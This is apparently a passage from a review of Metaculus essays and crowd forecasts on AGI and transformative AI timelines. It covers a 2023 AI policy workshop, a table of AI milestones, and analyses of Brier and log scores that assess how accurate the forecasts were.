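These percentages assume that transformative AI has not arrived by 2050. Someone who sees a 50% chance of it not arriving by then should give "Hard AI" an overall probability of about 10%, and someone who sees a 20% chance should give it about 4%. The top three explanations add up to 51%, which leaves an average of about 5% for each of the other nine or so. No single explanation accounts for most of the probability, so evidence against one does fairly little to rule out a long delay.

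The shares should also change as evidence comes in. Rapid progress in AI counts mainly against "Hard AI" and much less against "Ruined World", and it might even make "Stabilized World" more likely by alarming governments. Metaculus's forecasters now consider any long delay unlikely. In October 2026 they gave only a 25% chance that the harder AGI would arrive after October 2036. Even if all of that 25% fell after 2050 and AGI were the same as transformative AI, a 21% share would give "Hard AI" only about a 5% chance.

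Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a later question, covers some of the same outcomes. Its 220 forecasters gave 12% to "AI-Fizzle", in which progress runs out before AI changes much. The other four worlds have powerful AI and differ in how well things go for people. The list, named after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, has no obvious place for a deliberate pause or a catastrophe unrelated to AI, although steven0461 gave "Stabilized World" and "Ruined World" a combined 30%, so the 12% is not an estimate of the total chance of delay.

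### Few essays on AI policy

"Stabilized World" depends on governments, but the Journal published very little on what governments might do about AI. The clearest example of such work is *Explainable AI and Trust Issues*, which appears in the audio edition. Metaculus says it covers legal requirements for AI systems to be explainable, and how these affect people whose data is used by companies such as Google and Facebook.

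The essay takes its idea of trust from a paper by Jacovi and colleagues, who call an AI system trustworthy with respect to a "contract" if it can fulfill that contract. The contract for a recommendation algorithm, for instance, is to make good recommendations. People can trust an untrustworthy system, so a law that requires explanations could make people trust a system more without making it any more reliable.

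The Journal's most detailed forecasts on AI policy came from a workshop report published in May 2023 rather than a Fortified Essay. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day event that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause, much like steven0461's "Stabilized World", to human extinction. Subject experts then identified developments that could lead to each scenario, and mixed teams of experts and professional forecasters estimated how likely these developments were and how policy might change them.

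The participants saw little chance that the US would take policy action before 2027 that would reduce existential risk by more than a trivial amount. They gave a 15% chance to limits on computing capacity by 2027 and 15% to compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026. They gave a 7% chance to restrictions by 2027 on how programs can call AI models, intended to stop a model from calling itself to improve itself. About 20 people took part, but only five or six on average answered each question, and Aldred warned against treating the figures as fully authoritative.

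The forecast about reporting proved wrong within months. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the requirement did exist before the deadline.

The broader forecast has held up better. By the end of 2025, Congress had passed no broad law on frontier AI. It had passed narrower measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate deepfakes published without consent but does not address existential risk. Whether the 2023 order counts as "meaningful" is a matter of opinion, since nobody can measure how much a reporting rule reduces existential risk. The forecasts about particular policies are much easier to check.

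The participants thought an accident could make regulation more likely. They gave limits on computing power a 30% chance by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% if it did not. They also gave such a catastrophe an 80% chance by 2030, but the definition was broad and included any disaster that led one senior official from any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public.

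The participants also forecast what the policies would achieve. They put the chance that AI agents would improve the software around them at 90% without the restrictions on calling models and 67% with the restrictions. Aldred concluded that working to get the restrictions adopted could have a large effect if this kind of self-improvement was a serious worry. But a country that passed such a rule by 2027 would probably be more worried about AI in general and would take other precautions too, and those could account for some of the 23-point difference.

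The workshop also produced a mismatch like the one Hobbhahn had noticed. The median forecast was that four organisations would be at the forefront when transformative AI arrived, with an upper quartile of seven. Yet on another question, participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront in 2030, rising to 68% if the US limited computing power. The two questions may refer to different dates, and perhaps use different definitions. Since only five or six people answered each question, the two groups could also have been largely different.

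After the workshop, Metaculus covered AI policy more through forecasting questions than through essays. *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research* announced questions on the EU's AI Act and on safety teams at AI companies, drawn from a list by the consultancy Arb Research. Forecasters have also become more confident that Congress will pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models. In June 2026, Metaculus showed an 85% chance of this happening before 2030, based on 59 forecasters.

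## How accurate the crowd forecasts were, and how readers received the essays

Hobbhahn, steven0461 and other contestants based their arguments on the Metaculus crowd's forecasts, so their essays depend partly on how well that crowd predicts AI. The winning essay by the user AABoyles, *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* (2022), addressed this question. Others have since scored the forecasts more systematically.

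### Nine AI milestones

AABoyles started from a tweet by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, about things that had once been very hard for AI but no longer were. AABoyles reasoned that if progress had come sooner than Metaculus users expected, people should also expect transformative AI sooner. AABoyles counted progress as surprising if the crowd's predicted date had moved closer to the present, a test AABoyles admitted was "extremely simplistic". The first five rows below come from Brundage's tweet. AABoyles added the other four as things people were still waiting for.

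| Field | Surprise? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protein folding | No | AlphaFold had almost reached the target score by the time Metaculus asked |
| Image generation | Kinda | The predicted date for a manga magazine to credit an AI as author kept moving closer |
| StarCraft | Yes | An AI beat a professional when the crowd still expected a six-month wait |
| Poker with three or more players | No | The crowd was unsure, and its question expired two years before the breakthrough |
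| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | No | The organisers cancelled the competition, but AI did well on a similar test |
| Montezuma's Revenge (a video game) | Don't know yet, probably not | The predicted date had passed two and a half years earlier |
| Physical activity | Don't know yet | The crowd did not expect robots to assemble Lego or win football matches soon |
| Academic tests | Don't know yet | The crowd expected AI to advance about seven school grades in three years |
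| Programming | Yes | AI wrote working code sooner than the crowd expected |

AABoyles warned readers not to count the yeses, because several questions fitted their milestones poorly and nobody had decided beforehand what would count as a surprise. A good forecaster should also be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress, and Montezuma's Revenge was a case of slow progress. AABoyles concluded only that narrow AI had sometimes surprised forecasters, so transformative AI might too, and people should prepare for it early.

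That caution was sensible, because none of the three "no" answers is evidence that the crowd forecast well. In each case, the answer was nearly known or Metaculus had no usable question. Brundage had also picked things AI could already do, so the first five rows were very unlikely to include a disappointment.

In March 2023, 11 months after the contest closed, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The crowd had expected roughly this level within about three years, so the result was early but not very surprising. On programming, AABoyles was probably right that the crowd was too pessimistic about when AI would write more difficult code. By the end of 2025, the best model could fix 80.9% of the real software problems in a test called SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict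 2025 AI progress*.

The rows on Montezuma's Revenge and robots are harder to update because their questions are so specific. One question required an AI to master the game within 50 million frames of play, when the best system AABoyles knew of had used 1.2 billion. If such a question stays open, researchers may simply have lost interest in it.

AABoyles also expected AI to master forecasting one day. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses how AI systems now compare with Metaculus's community and professional forecasters.

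### Whether the crowd expected too much or too little

The forecaster Charles Dillon had already made a more careful check in July 2021, using 64 resolved AI questions. Dillon used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. For 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date, the median forecasts implied that about 17 would, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, there would have been about a 2.5% chance of a total that low. But AI developments tend to arrive together, which makes a low total less surprising. Dillon considered the result only weak evidence that the community had expected too much progress.

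Six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than the crowd expected, but late events had not yet had time to happen, so Dillon also checked the open questions. The crowd had given five events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and only two had happened. On 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than forecast in eight and slower in eight. Only two of the 16 results fell within the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have been, so the forecasters were far too confident.

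Two years later, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto used the weighted Metaculus prediction at the time each question closed. Overall, the forecasts were not consistently too high or too low, but forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, although that could have been chance.

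In a discussion of the results, Prieto blamed the largest misses on computing power on a jump in graphics chip prices that had little to do with AI and was probably caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Prieto was 80% confident that the forecasters really had underestimated benchmark results, but expected them to learn from the error.

Dillon's result and Prieto's are compatible. A benchmark score rises when any laboratory does better, whereas many yes-or-no questions require someone to attempt a specific task and publish the result. Dillon found cases where performance had not improved because apparently nobody had tried.

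More recent evidence comes mostly from other groups of forecasters. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exact for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%), and too low for Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills (62% against 82%). The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI thought this explained only part of the gap. The forecasters were not especially sceptical about AI, since half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

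In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions about the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In *Hurtling through 2026*, another forecaster reviewed their own predictions and found that, by early March, their forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious.

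Recent forecasters have therefore mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, whereas Dillon tentatively found the opposite in 2021. The Metaculus crowd probably includes many of the same people, so it may have made the same mistake, but these studies did not score its forecasts.

### Whether the forecasts beat chance

Forecasts with no overall bias can still be useless, so analysts also measured how close the forecasts were to the actual outcomes. For yes-or-no questions they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

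In *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions* (March 2023), Grilo reported that the community prediction scored 0.126 across all questions but 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence". Grilo otherwise praised the site but concluded that these AI forecasts were close to random. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who both worked for Metaculus, published a reply that year and paraphrased this conclusion as "near chance".

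Their first objection was that Grilo's figure covered only one of the several categories under which Metaculus had filed AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community scored 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction 0.182. Grilo had already mentioned the other categories and pointed out that the Metaculus prediction did much better than the community.

Their other objection was that the score depends on how hard the questions are. A forecaster who knows the true probability of an event, p, has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for an event with a 60% chance. Even that forecaster would, on average, score worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probabilities all lay between 30% and 70%. Mühlbacher and Scoblic also simulated the 64 questions assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the community still scored worse than 0.207 in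 nearly a quarter of the simulations.

This is a good defence of the forecasters' skill, but it does less to show that the forecasts are useful. A forecast of 50% for a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the toss. Decision-makers need forecasts that improve on ignorance, and 0.207 is only 17% below 0.25, the score from always answering 50%. The community's score on all subjects is about half of 0.25.

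Grilo looked at the question again in April, in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (2023). A simple rule based on how often earlier questions in the same categories had resolved yes scored 0.248 on AI questions, against 0.210 for the community and 0.160 for the Metaculus prediction. Grilo equated the community's score with that of a forecaster who always gives 54% to whichever outcome occurs. Real forecasts vary much more, but the comparison shows how small the average advantage over chance was. "Near chance" is roughly right for the community's yes-or-no forecasts but too harsh for the Metaculus prediction.

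The crowd did better on numerical questions. Mühlbacher and Scoblic treated each numerical forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts about whether the answer would fall below each possible value, and averaged the Brier scores. Over 88 questions, the community scored 0.096 and the Metaculus prediction 0.103, while spreading probability evenly over the permitted range would have scored 0.172. Mühlbacher and Scoblic put the chance of luck alone producing that gap at less than 0.1%. But an even spread is a weak baseline, because it treats far-fetched values as being as likely as plausible ones.

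Prieto's tournament questions were also numerical, and Prieto thought Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" on them. Its average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. A log score depends on how much probability a forecast gives to the correct value. If the logarithms are to base 2, the tournament forecasts typically gave the correct value about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would have, and forecasts across the site gave it about 4.5 times as much.

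About 70% of the tournament forecasts did better than one that gave every outcome the same probability. Mühlbacher defended this figure by noting that even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice would do better only two times in three, because unlikely totals sometimes come up. Mühlbacher also thought it unfair to compare the tournament with the rest of the site, since many tournament questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

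### What the record says about AGI dates

The essays relied on forecasts reaching decades ahead, but almost none of the scored questions reached that far. In a reply to a reader, Grilo broke down the scores in the "artificial intelligence" category by how long before resolution each forecast was made.

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
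| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

Forecasting a year ahead, the community did slightly worse than someone who always said 50%. The Metaculus prediction did much better, but on only 13 questions. There was only one question at three years, and at five years Grilo could score only eight questions on the whole site, none in this category. Prieto found no sign that accuracy in the tournament got worse between horizons of under one year and about two years, which is reassuring but is very little evidence about accuracy at 15 years.

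More resolved questions would be of limited help, because people who agree about next year's benchmarks can disagree by decades about AGI. In Epoch AI's survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later were about equally accurate about 2025. Epoch AI cited Erdil as someone who expects AGI to take decades for reasons other than slow progress on benchmarks. The disagreement is largely about what high scores mean for the rest of the economy, which can't be settled by the scores themselves.

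Forecasts about AGI also depend on how Metaculus defines it, and the crowd has moved its predicted dates by many years since 2022. At least one of its long-range forecasts was far too late. Its median date for settling the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, but the proof came in November 2026. Mühlbacher and Scoblic warned that a good record on AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

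### How readers received the essays

There is little evidence of how readers received the essays. The clearest case of later use by researchers is Erdil's *Phase Transitions and AGI*, which Epoch AI included in a review of forecasts for AGI and transformative AI. Epoch staff weighted five forecasts based on explicit models by how much they trusted each one. Erdil's essay, a contest entry among much longer research reports, received 0.16. Bio Anchors received 0.50, a report by Davidson received 0.28, and the other two received 0.03 each.

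At least three staff members gave the essay 0.08 or less, so others must have valued it far more to produce that average. Erdil also worked at Epoch AI, which makes the review less independent evidence of the essay's reputation. This one case can't show how many people read the contest essays or whether the essays changed anyone's mind, and the prizes reflect only the judges' opinion.

### How readers received the forecasts

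People argued much more about the crowd's forecasts. In April 2023, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* used Grilo's second study to dispute the claim that AI is impossible to predict. It compared the simple rule's score of 0.248 with the Metaculus prediction's 0.160, although using the community's 0.210 would have shown a smaller gap. It also acknowledged that forecasters had a smaller advantage on AI than on most subjects.

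Critics have questioned how much thought goes into the forecasts. One forecaster argued on the EA Forum that Metaculus rewards users for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than 20% of those who made AI forecasts had done as much work as reading one long report on AI risk. The forecaster also disliked that anyone with an account could contribute to the average.

The 20% is a guess, but the scores give the objection some support. On yes-or-no questions about AI, giving more weight to users with good records improved the score from 0.207 to 0.182. Grilo also found that the AI questions with the most predictions tended to have the worst scores, though with only 33 questions this could easily be chance. On numerical questions, which include those about when AGI will arrive, the weighting did not improve the scores. Mühlbacher explained that the Metaculus prediction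 also pushes forecasts towards greater confidence, which makes them worse when the crowd is already overconfident.

Epoch AI was more favourable in its review of timelines. Among five forecasts based on judgment, its staff gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23, more than Ajeya Cotra (0.17), Holden Karnofsky (0.12) or a survey of 738 AI researchers (0.08). Only Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, received more (0.40). That ranking is partly consistent with the critic's view, since it puts a selected group well above the open crowd. Epoch AI considered Metaculus's general record strong but its accuracy on long-range AI questions unclear. The Metaculus forecast it used, from October 2022, came from 314 forecasters and had a median date of 2039 for AGI.
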